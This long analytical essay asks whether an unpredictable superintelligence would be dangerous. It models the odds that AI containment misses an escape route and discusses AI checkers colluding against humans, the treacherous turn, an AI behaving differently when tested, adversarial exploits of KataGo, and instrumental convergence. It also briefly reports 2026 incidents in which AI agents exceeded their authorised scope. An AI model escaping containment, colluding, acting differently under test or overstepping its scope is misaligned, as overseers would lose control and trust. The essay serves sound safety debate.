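Suppose there are 100 ways out of the prison, and the builders have a 99% chance of foreseeing each one, independently of the others. Their chance of foreseeing all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With 500 ways out, it is about 0.7%. On average, they miss one of the 100 routes, or five of the 500. To have a 99% chance of foreseeing all 100, they would need a 99.99% chance of foreseeing each.

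If the AI wants to leave, finds every route that the builders missed and can use any of them, these are also the chances that the prison holds. The calculation assumes that the builders close every route they foresee. If each measure works only 99% of the time, the prison with 100 routes holds 13% of the time.

A less capable AI might not find the routes that the builders missed. The table shows how often the prison holds if the AI finds each missed route with a given probability, again assuming independence.

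| Chance that the AI finds a missed route | Prison with 100 routes holds | Prison with 500 routes holds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% |

If builders foresee 99% of the routes, an AI that finds only one in ten of the routes they missed is no more dangerous than a perfect searcher facing builders who foresee 99.9%. But the AI's chances can improve with time. If it has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular route, and nobody notices its failed attempts, it has about a 96% chance of finding that route within a month.

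The AI's chance of finding a route is probably also related to whether people overlook it. An AI that thinks much as people do will tend to miss the same routes, while one that thinks very differently may easily find routes that people consider obscure.

Correlation between the routes themselves helps the builders. Suppose the 100 routes fall into ten families of ten, such as ten ways of sending a radio signal, and anyone who thinks of one route in a family thinks of them all. The builders still have a 99% chance of foreseeing each route, but they need to foresee only ten separate families, so they foresee all 100 routes about 90% of the time. If the 500 routes fall into fifty such families, the builders foresee them all about 61% of the time.

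The smaller prison still has one missed route on average, because when the builders miss a family, they miss ten routes together. This gives a poor searcher ten chances to find one. If the AI finds each missed route 10% of the time, the prison with ten families holds about 94% of the time, compared with 90% if the routes are independent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could supply real ones. Unlike the legal moves in a chess position, the ways out of a building that people work in can't be counted. The calculation therefore can't give the probability that a real plan fails, but it does explain why builders can be very good at foreseeing individual routes and still have a poor chance of foreseeing them all.

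### Lists, limits and goals

The calculation applies only to plans that require their designers to list the AI's possible strategies, such as the prison and the attempt in Section 4 to penalise a thousand harmful actions one by one. Such a plan is safe only if the list is complete, so the argument from unpredictability fully applies to it.

Other plans set a limit that holds whatever strategy the AI chooses. A computer without electricity can't do anything, so nobody needs to know what it would have done. Similarly, an operator who allows an AI only to answer yes or no may be unable to predict the answer, but he can check before he asks that either would be acceptable. This check works only for very small outputs. Twenty yes-or-no answers can combine in about a million ways, and a page of text offers far more possibilities than anyone could consider.

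A supposed limit on an AI may be only a list of the routes its designers thought to block, as when they isolate a computer from the internet by removing every connection they can think of. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees, and calls them unhackable. But a proof about software covers only what the software does. An AI that turned its memory into a radio transmitter would get around the proof without refuting it. One way to tell a limit from a list is to ask whether a newly discovered trick would force the designers to change anything.

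A limit can also make an AI too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI six months later. He therefore thinks a safe project must use its AI for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop others from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, though he says he wouldn't recommend this.

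He argues that an AI capable of such an act would know things its operators don't, so they couldn't work out all the consequences of its plan by inspecting it. This part of his argument depends on unpredictability, and it applies to people who approve an AI's plans as well as those who try to block them. The rest is a claim about competition, which would matter even if the operators could predict everything.

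Designers who choose an AI's goal don't need to foresee its strategies either. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of doing this. One is to build an AI that follows humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, so that nobody ever needs to stop it. The other is to build one that doesn't fully share people's goals but still lets them correct it or switch it off. He thinks neither would work on a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to teach in one go and being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. These reasons would apply even if the designers could foresee the AI's every move.

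Unpredictability affects these plans indirectly, because designers may end up making a list after all. Arbital illustrates this with an AI that fetches coffee and has a shutdown button. If the designers add a clause that makes the AI want the button to exist, it will want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to be able to press the button when they wish, it will try to influence what they wish. If they then make it want to shut down after someone presses the button, it will build another agent to fetch the coffee. Designers who keep adding clauses are trying to foresee every way around the previous one. The page calls designing an AI that never comes into conflict with its operators a major open problem.

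Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* classifies safety measures by how they relate to what the AI wants. A directed AI with full internet access uses it for good because it wants to. A limited AI does nothing with a new internet connection because its programmers haven't approved that domain for it to think about. Opposition means preventing an AI from doing something it would do if it could, for example by keeping it offline inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. By this definition, a lever that cuts off the electricity is also opposition, even though it works without a list. The article supports installing the lever, but only as a last resort.

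### What "already failed" can mean

Arbital recommends keeping such measures in reserve because if a program makes them necessary by looking for a way to outwit its designers, their design and methodology have "already failed". This repeats Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that designers have already lost if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly. The warning can be read as a rule for designers or as a forecast of what the AI will achieve.

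The rule shows designers where to look for the mistake. Everything that happens inside a computer results from code that somebody chose to run, so if an AI searches for a way to hurt people, its designers set that search in motion. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it down. The rule applies even if the AI finds no way to escape. If an AI does try to escape, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions was wrong, because blocking the escape route and carrying on would leave that assumption uncorrected.

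Read as a forecast, "already failed" means that the AI will get out. Its search for an escape route shows only that it wants to get out, which is the third of the four premises. For the forecast to be true, a route must also exist, and the AI must find it and be able to use it.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the rule held but the forecast didn't. About half of a reactor's core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside. The plant had failed, but anyone who forecast a massive release of radiation because the core had melted would have been wrong.

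Confusing the forecast with the rule can lead to two mistakes. Someone who believes the forecast may see no point in containment, even as a fallback. Someone who has seen containment stop an escape may conclude that the rule is too strict, even though the escape attempt was evidence of a fault in the design.

The rule doesn't depend on Vinge's Principle, so it also applies to machines that are not superintelligent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, and both paused some work while they strengthened safeguards.

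### One machine against humanity

Paul Christiano, another researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted Yudkowsky's forecast in one case, writing that if incredibly powerful AIs with the wrong goals were already running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over its future.

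Christiano doubted that people would meet such machines unprepared. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first on which a mistake would be fatal to everyone. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that people can't learn anything from earlier failures. Researchers can already study small-scale models of how alignment fails. He also thought that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research.

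Drexler, the engineer whose proposal for confining superhuman machines Vinge criticised in 1993, had rejected the picture of a lone machine in a 2019 report. He argued that a large collection of AI services could provide general intelligence without a single agent, with each service doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Because many groups develop AI, he found it hard to imagine one box containing more AI capability than the rest of the world.

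Drexler also distinguished "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from what Bostrom called superpowers. An AI has a superpower only if its abilities in some area, such as hacking or strategy, substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler argued that an AI could be superintelligent without having any superpowers if the rest of the world were well prepared.

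The first step of the four-step argument compares the AI with unaided people. If people have AIs of similar ability working for them, Vinge's Principle no longer implies that the defenders can't foresee an attack.

Drexler proposed using such AIs to prepare the world. Competing teams of them would invent attacks and defences, using simulations biased in the attackers' favour. Defenders would then have far more resources than they were likely to need. Defenders would also watch untrusted actors closely enough to set an upper bound on what those actors could physically do. That bound is a limit in the sense used above, but the attacks the teams invent form a list. The list would be much better than one people could write, though Drexler thought a thorough search would need designs for something close to every possible technology. He acknowledged that his sketch left many questions unexplored.

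### AIs that check other AIs

Drexler's proposal depends on trusting the AIs that do the checking, and Yudkowsky expects them to conspire. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs nanotechnology, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The first can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design, even without knowing what the checker wants, and a sufficiently intelligent checker can verify this commitment. In a world with twenty superintelligences, he expects them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

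Drexler argued that designers can make such conspiracies difficult. A conspiracy is fragile if it needs many participants, if a single defector can expose it and if the participants have different histories and objectives. It is also harder if each AI makes a decision only once, can't see most of what the others do and knows little about their circumstances. Designers would often want these conditions anyway. To get good answers, they might ask several competing systems for proposals and have a variety of critics review the proposals, using copies that remember nothing from one problem to the next.

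Drexler also considered the worst case, in which each AI can deduce a great deal about the world from very little information. Such an AI might deduce that others like it exist and try to cooperate with them. But it should also deduce that some of the others are different and have the job of catching it out, which would make deception risky.

Christiano thought early powerful AIs would be too messy to reason about one another's code and would have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do. He also argued that a system of checks need not rely on the AIs' incentives, because training can keep searching until it finds an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. In his view, Yudkowsky's position holds only if AIs will cooperate against people and nothing people can check and train for will work as a safeguard.

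Much of this disagreement is about timing. Yudkowsky's staples example explicitly requires more than human-level intelligence, while Christiano was writing about early systems. Each could be right about his own case. It then matters whether early systems can do enough useful safety work before AIs like the one in Yudkowsky's example exist.

People would also have to check some of this work themselves, and the two men disagree about whether they could. Yudkowsky thinks that no output powerful enough to save the world is also simple enough for people to verify. Christiano replied that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. His evidence comes mostly from fields where researchers aren't trying to harm the people who check their work, so it is weaker support for the claim that people could check the work of an AI that may be trying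 to harm them.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Christiano also noticed an asymmetry in how Yudkowsky treats ideas that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky accepts that future AIs will think of attacks that nobody can describe now. But when he criticises a line of safety research, he tends to attack particular versions of it, even though future researchers will choose versions that nobody has thought of yet. Christiano believed that Yudkowsky was treating a difference in degree as a difference in kind.

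Drexler had already pointed out that we can't know what developers will discover in future safety research, but we can be fairly confident about what kinds of things they will know. Small aircraft crashed before large ones, and low-power nuclear reactions came before explosions. In the same way, the builders of advanced AI will have learned from earlier systems that surprised them or went wrong. This is similar to outcome prediction, since we can predict that people will learn something useful without predicting what it will be.

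Yudkowsky answers that science normally allows people to fail and try again. Young researchers start out optimistic and become cynical as they discover how hard the problem is. If the first major failure kills everyone, no one survives to learn from it. He also expects some problems to appear only in AIs already intelligent enough to be dangerous, so smaller failures won't reveal them.

Christiano also argued that hopes for safety can be "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several could be enough. If there were five independent hopes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from Christiano.) But if all five depend on the same assumption, the chance may be no better than 20%. Yudkowsky expects safeguards to fail together, because he thinks a rapid gain in an AI's abilities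 may break many of them at once.

People who need only one hope to succeed therefore do better if their hopes are uncorrelated. In the prison, correlation helped the builders, because they had to foresee every route and related routes were easier to foresee.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revisited his report four years after publishing it. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) He thought his model of AI as a collection of services fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. But he said that a single language model's ability to provide many services significantly undercut his argument that general agents would be too complex to be worth building. He now thought such agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and that someone would probably build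 them. He stressed that he had never meant to dismiss concerns about dangerous agents, only to add to the possibilities people considered.

To support his view on collusion, he pointed out that developers can use training and instructions to make copies of a language model behave differently, and needn't let them communicate or remember anything. Designers can therefore create the conditions he recommended, but companies may not do so, since an AI that remembers its earlier work and cooperates with others can be more useful.

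Yudkowsky still held his position in 2025, as the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representatives of opposing camps and identifies a more specific dispute over how hard it would be to stop at an AI that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Anyone who plans to use AI to build defences against more dangerous AI needs to be able to stop there for a while.

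The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, criticised one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His approach to safety is to control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough that people can use their work. Researchers are also developing ways to limit the harm AI models could do if they worked against their overseers. The argument from unpredictability applies to controlling an AI's options to the extent that the controls depend on someone having thought of each option in advance, and it applies only indirectly to controlling its motivations.

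## When does the weaker side win anyway?

The forecast that Kasparov will beat a club player assumes that both start with the same pieces, that the club player knows of no flaw in Kasparov's play, and that skill decides the game. A weaker side can win when one of these assumptions is false. Chess programs far stronger than any human have lost games they started without a rook, and Go programs far stronger than any human have lost to an amateur who had learned their weaknesses. Some critics also argue that skill decides much less in the real world than it does in board games.

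### Chess with pieces missing

Strong chess players have long given weaker opponents material odds by starting without one or more pieces. Since 2024, volunteers have developed versions of the chess program Leela that play well from such positions. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes these versions, wrote in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that the version trained to play without a knight would win every game against any human if it had all its pieces, except perhaps for one draw in many thousands of games.

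The table lists some of the main contests. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in classical chess each has an hour or more.

| Human side | Human rating | Leela starts without | Speed | Score, human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | about 2690 | a knight | rapid and blitz | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang | 2687 | a knight | rapid and blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | about 2800 | a knight | blitz | 2–14 |
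| Hikaru Nakamura | about 2800 | a rook | blitz | 4.5–9.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 2714 on average | a rook | mostly blitz | 14.5–44.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | 2166 on average | a rook | classical | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong | over 2700 (blitz) | a queen, for the human's knight | blitz | 20–14 |

Kaufman (posting as lkaufman, 2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, called Liang the highest-rated player on record to accept a knight from a program. Navara, with almost the same rating, had won comfortably with the same handicap nine months earlier, in March 2024. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the important change between the two matches was a new neural network trained specifically for odds games. The earlier version used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent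 is weaker.

This assumption matters because a program that assumes perfect replies rates nearly every move as losing when it is a knight down, so it has little basis for choosing a tricky one. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who compiled statistics on the early odds games, found that playing the best moves matters much less in them than creating and maintaining tension, which often requires the program to give up another pawn or two.

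Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the highest-rated players in the world, played three matches against the chess engine Leela. He drew the one in which Leela had no queen and each side had about a minute, and lost the other two. He was surprised to lose with an extra rook, which he had expected to help more than an extra knight. Even his 2–14 loss was much better than other top grandmasters had done against the same version. Another grandmaster, Nikita Petrov, won nine one-minute games, drew twelve and lost twelve with an extra queen, according to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025).

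People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a contest with prize money and anti-cheating measures, in which each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, up to twelve games at once on one graphics card. Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five.

A player's performance rating is the rating for which the Elo formula predicts the score the player actually made. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2321 in Jerusalem and 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, so Kaufman put the effect of the extra time at about 600 points. He estimated that in classical chess, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. We can't calculate how much a missing rook lowers Leela's rating,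 because Leela with all its pieces rarely even draws against a human, and the formula can't estimate a rating difference unless the stronger side sometimes fails to win.

The queen-for-knight games came from a 2026 public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters fell well short at the main time limit, and the runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 points to Leela's 32. Xiong won the prize after a losing first day. He credited the many one-minute games he had already played against the version without a queen.

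### What the odds games imply

These results are good evidence that resources can outweigh skill. A player rated 2400 would lose practically every even game against Leela, but can expect to score about half with an extra rook and time to think. With a large enough advantage, the opponent's skill stops mattering. Anyone who has learned how to checkmate a lone king with a king and queen can do it against the best possible defence.

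Leela's odds games are also evidence that people misjudge how large an advantage they need. Kaufman wrote that for decades everyone would have thought a rook's head start was obviously enough for a master in classical chess. But even a player who starts a rook ahead has to play very accurately. Kaufman checked the Jerusalem games with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy score below 97%, while some players had lost with scores above 90%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually, in complicated positions, until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

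In a conflict with an AI, people would start far ahead in resources. They have the factories, power stations and armies, while a new AI might control only the computers it runs on. But nobody knows whether this advantage is more like an extra rook or a queen against a lone king. Kaufman could estimate break-even points because the odds versions of Leela had played more than a million games by December 2025. No such record exists for people against a superintelligence. Even in chess, the handicap that was enough for Navara in March was not enough for Liang in December.

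Defenders of the chess comparison also point out that an AI that starts with fewer resources could gain more. A chess program can regain material only through its opponent's mistakes or by promoting a pawn, but an AI might earn money, copy itself or persuade people to work for it. It could also behave well until it was strong enough to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. And an AI might invent new weapons, as early humans did, whereas chess pieces can't gain new abilities.

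The odds games suggest that the side with more resources should simplify the contest. The five players who won at rook odds in Jerusalem simplified into endgames they knew how to win. With fewer pieces on the board, the stronger player has fewer chances to set problems. The equivalent with an AI would be to limit it to narrow tasks with few tools, and to make sure that it can't quietly acquire more. This is a limit in the sense of Section 5, and it works only as long as people keep to it.

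A time advantage may be harder to arrange. In Jerusalem, people had an hour and a half while Leela had a few minutes. But an AI that thinks much faster than people would gain from any conflict that moved too quickly for them to follow.

### The flaw in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human.

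In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, another Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, even though it doesn't play Go well. The program lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

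Under the Elo formula, a 97% score against KataGo implies an advantage of about 600 points, which would make the attacker the best Go player in the world. But human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, can beat it, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

People can use the method too. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He had learned it from the attacking program's games. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training.

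Attempts to repair this weakness have gone badly. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three remedies: training on hand-made positions of the kind the attack exploits, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with new versions of the ring. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy in Section 4, except that here the researchers were blocking attacks to protect the superhuman program.

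The result is encouraging for anyone hoping to beat a superintelligence because KataGo lost despite its strength. It is also at least a distant precedent for Casper's suggestion that a superintelligence might have stable delusions. The forecast that KataGo would beat an amateur had an excellent record, but that record came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

Defenders of the chess comparison reply that a program found the method by playing a huge number of games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult as it searched for moves. People could not practise this way on a superintelligence that was already free. KataGo also had no way to notice that it kept losing to the same trick, while a superintelligence could study its defeats.

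The reply is strong for people who face the machine unprepared, but weaker for its developers, who have the copy that the attackers needed. They can run it as often as they like and use other programs to look for flaws. But a superintelligence, unlike KataGo, might recognise a test and behave differently during it. KataGo's flaw is also a reason for caution about using AIs to check other AIs, because the checker may have blind spots that the other AI could find.

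### Is there a single scale of skill?

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is about whether one mind can simply be better than another. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is a small-town chess player who believes he is in the game's "top tier", where everyone has different strengths and nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master rated 2400, odds that would require a rating of about 2330. He loses, then offers to team up with the master so each can cover the other's weaknesses. Later he argues that humans have reached the top tier of intelligence, so nothing can be much smarter than they are.

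Tessa, a young woman who argues with Humman, explains that an Elo rating only requires that if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carol, then Ann will usually beat Carol. Chess players didn't have to fit this pattern, but they mostly do. The rating doesn't assume that a single mechanism in a player's head produces their skill. She asks Humman to picture an arrow for every position, showing which of two players would probably choose the better move and by how much. About nine in ten of the arrows point the same way.

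She also responds to people who hope to exploit a blind spot. A weakness helps only an opponent who can find it, and even if other International Masters may see where the visitor is weak, that doesn't mean Humman can.

Some readers who accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion objected to the arrows. apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a sequel to the story, points out that the value of a move depends on the opponent. Top players prepare openings that a program rates slightly worse when they expect a particular opponent not to know them. In blitz they may give up half a pawn to reach a position that the opponent will handle badly. A move that loses against perfect play can even be the right one if the winning alternative is a long, difficult line that the player is likely to get wrong.

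A commenter on the story made the same point with two imaginary programs that never turn a won position into a drawn one, or a drawn one into a lost one. The first sets traps whenever it safely can, and beats every human. The second offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn, and otherwise gives its opponent as few chances to go wrong as possible. If chess is a draw with best play, the second program never beats anyone who keeps to drawn positions, and might end up with a beginner's rating even though both programs play perfectly.

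Another commenter cited 2020 research from DeepMind that compared real games to a spinning top, with height representing skill. The top is wide at middling levels, where many styles beat one another in cycles, and narrows toward the tip as players approach perfection. On this picture, Humman's mistake is to think he is near the tip. A third reader added that even where the top is wide, the gap in skill between two random players will usually matter more than their styles.

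The critics mostly correct Yudkowsky's argument rather than refute it. Elo ratings predict results well among people who play one another in the ordinary way, and apriiori agrees that a machine able to trounce humanity is possible in principle. KataGo shows that a single scale of skill breaks down against an opponent trained to beat one particular player.

That exception could just as easily favour the machine. Leela's odds versions choose moves that are worse against perfect play because people handle the resulting positions badly. They specialise in beating humans, much as Wang's program specialises in beating KataGo. A superintelligence with a lot of information about people could specialise in the same way.

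Humman's position is also easy to argue against. One commenter complained that nobody in a serious debate about AI denies that some minds are smarter than others. More serious critics accept that AI will be much better than people at many tasks, but doubt how much this would help it take over the world.

### How far ahead intelligence can see

The best-known version of this doubt comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They assumed that AI would one day far surpass people in many fields, and they distinguished short-term goals from long-term ones. Someone can judge the results of a short-term goal, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, on their own merits. With a long-term goal, such as running a country or taking over the world, nobody can judge success with confidence until the strategy has run its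 course.

Like Drexler, they argued that people facing an AI with long-term goals would have AIs of their own, in this case ones with short-term goals. They imagined two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The AI company would win easily only if AI were also far better at long-term strategy, which they doubted.

Barak and Edelman's main reason was that a better forecaster's advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin for the next few days, but further ahead, both do no better than the average for the time of year. They expected the same of economies and politics, where many people react to one another. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by working through every reply, but in a world full of accidents, a plan that depends on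 a long chain of expected replies will soon go wrong.

Barak and Edelman supported this with a study of Swedish men who had taken cognitive tests on entering the army. On average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2. If fast thinking were the key to leadership, they argued, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

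The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Chief executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations for the smallest group to 0.85 for the largest, which suggests ability does help. People also become leaders for many reasons besides competence. And the comparison lies within the human range, so it is little evidence about a mind far outside that range.

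They also thought that long-term strategy would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results. If any action can lead to a dead end, the chance that a plan reaches its reward shrinks exponentially with the plan's length. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try again, but nobody can return a country to an earlier state. Since they wrote, developers have made reinforcement learning a routine part of training language models, so this obstacle now looks smaller. That progress may not extend to training an AI on strategies that take years to play out.

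A reader replied that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another denied that engineers and scientists work only on short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many companies plan only for the next quarter and many politicians only for the next election.

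Chess raises a further problem for Barak and Edelman. As they noted, teams of humans and programs regularly beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman could answer that winning a chess game is a short-term goal, but their human chief executive is useful only if AI never gets so good at strategy that a human adds nothing there too.

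### Chaos and luck

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued that a superintelligence may have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because it is too hard for any intelligence to do well. They used forecasting chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, as an example of the second kind. Weather simulations, for instance, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

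More intelligence helps so little because the error in a forecast grows exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it grows to e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some size E, after d × log₂(E/e) days. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, and a million times more precisely by only about twenty. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be, however intelligent the observer.

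Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. July will probably be warmer than January, for example, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson added that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably. They found evidence that single neurons and small groups of them can behave chaotically, and thought this probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, though it is unproven. If so, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people.

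Barak and Edelman also doubted that an advantage in intelligence helps much with manipulation, and gave the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. But the owner can usually get the bone by offering the dog some meat.

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that a capable agent will choose plans that don't depend on forecasting chaotic events. A commenter in the forum discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that work without such forecasts. People already plan this way when they build a roof to stay dry next year without knowing when it will rain. A commenter in the same discussion wrote that nobody should expect to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead anyway.

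Luck helps the weaker side most when the contest is short. If the stronger side wins each round 55% of the time, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

The stronger side is more likely to lose if it has to succeed every time. An AI that is secretly gathering resources has to avoid detection every time, just as the builders of the prison in Section 5 have to foresee every escape route. The AI could improve its odds by taking fewer risks, but would then gather resources more slowly.

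Chaos limits an agent less when the agent can use feedback. An agent that can watch events and correct its course, as the thermostat in Section 3 does, needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. Chaos is a much greater obstacle to a plan that has to be fixed in advance, or that depends on one irreversible step going right.

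## If a superintelligence is unpredictable, how can anyone predict that it would be dangerous?

If nobody can know anything about a mind smarter than their own, nobody can know that such a mind would be dangerous. It might be kind, or it might take no interest in people. Arguing from unpredictability to danger therefore seems self-defeating. Vinge's critics raised the underlying problem in 1998, in the discussion that Hanson organised.

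### The critics of 1998

Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for several claims at once: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He thought it unfortunate that some people included unpredictability in the definition, because this tended to create "a mental block". Unpredictability in this sense means that people can never know more than the little they know now about the world after superintelligence. If that were true, Bostrom wrote, nobody would have a reason to try to make things go well, because nobody could tell what effect their present actions would have.

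He thought people could make some forecasts with reasonable confidence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected several competing ones to follow some of the rules of economics. He also proposed forecasting from a superintelligence's values. It would have great power to make the world match whatever it valued, so the future would run along one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each ending in the state that best satisfied some value. A forecaster who knew the value might still not know what that state looked like. For example, someone certain that a machine wanted as much pleasure as possible might not know what arrangement of matter would produce it.

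Bostrom's forecasts depended on whether the builders gave the machine the values they intended. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce a machine whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Five years later he introduced the paperclip maximiser, which became the standard example of a machine with a dangerous goal.

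Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, passed on a complaint from the transhumanist Anders Sandberg. Sandberg said that many discussions end with "But we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world!", much as religious believers end theirs with the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless. Hanson agreed, and objected to the comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't reason abstractly at all, whereas people can, so a smarter mind could explain a new concept to them. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities" rather than stop at a wall.

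The butterfly that Finney described to the Extropians predicts harm from people, and he pointed out that its instinct needs no detail about them beyond "possible threat". The butterfly is usually wrong, since few passers-by carry nets, but fleeing takes little effort and staying could be fatal. A warning can therefore be worth heeding even if it is probably false. However, giving up advanced AI would be a far greater sacrifice for people than a short flight is for a butterfly, so they need a better estimate of the danger than the butterfly has.

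### A known player with an unknown goal

The usual reply is that people can predict the outcome of a superintelligence's actions without predicting the actions, just as a club player can expect to lose to Kasparov without foreseeing how.

The reply works against Vinge's strongest wording, but it doesn't yet show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The club player knows that Kasparov wants to win and that the club player loses if he does. With an AI, observers may know neither what it wants nor whether its success would hurt anyone, so they can't predict harm just from being sure that it will get its way.

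Defenders of the argument fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The simplest example is staying in existence. A robot can't fetch coffee, make paperclips or cure diseases if someone has destroyed it. Other proposed examples are money, energy, computing power, information and protection of the agent's goals from tampering.

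Arbital compares this to finding a huge alien machine. An engineer who saw superconducting cables in it could conclude that it moved electricity efficiently, and that someone very capable had built it, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an observer might expect an AI to gather resources without knowing what it would do with them. To predict harm, the observer would also have to show that gathering those resources would hurt people, either because the AI takes things they need or because it treats them as an obstacle.

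### Why most goals favour having more options

The strongest recent defence comes from Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He set out to prove a version of the thesis without assuming anything about what the agent wants. His agent gives every possible final outcome a score, called a utility, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws the scores at random under three conditions:

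1. The draw favours no outcome over another.
2. It rules out no set of scores in advance.
3. It almost never gives every outcome the same score, because an agent with such scores would have no goal.

An agent's power in a given situation is the range of results it can bring about, including gambles as well as certainties. A situation that offers everything another offers and something more gives the agent more power. Tarsney proved that a random agent is more likely than not to choose that situation over the other.

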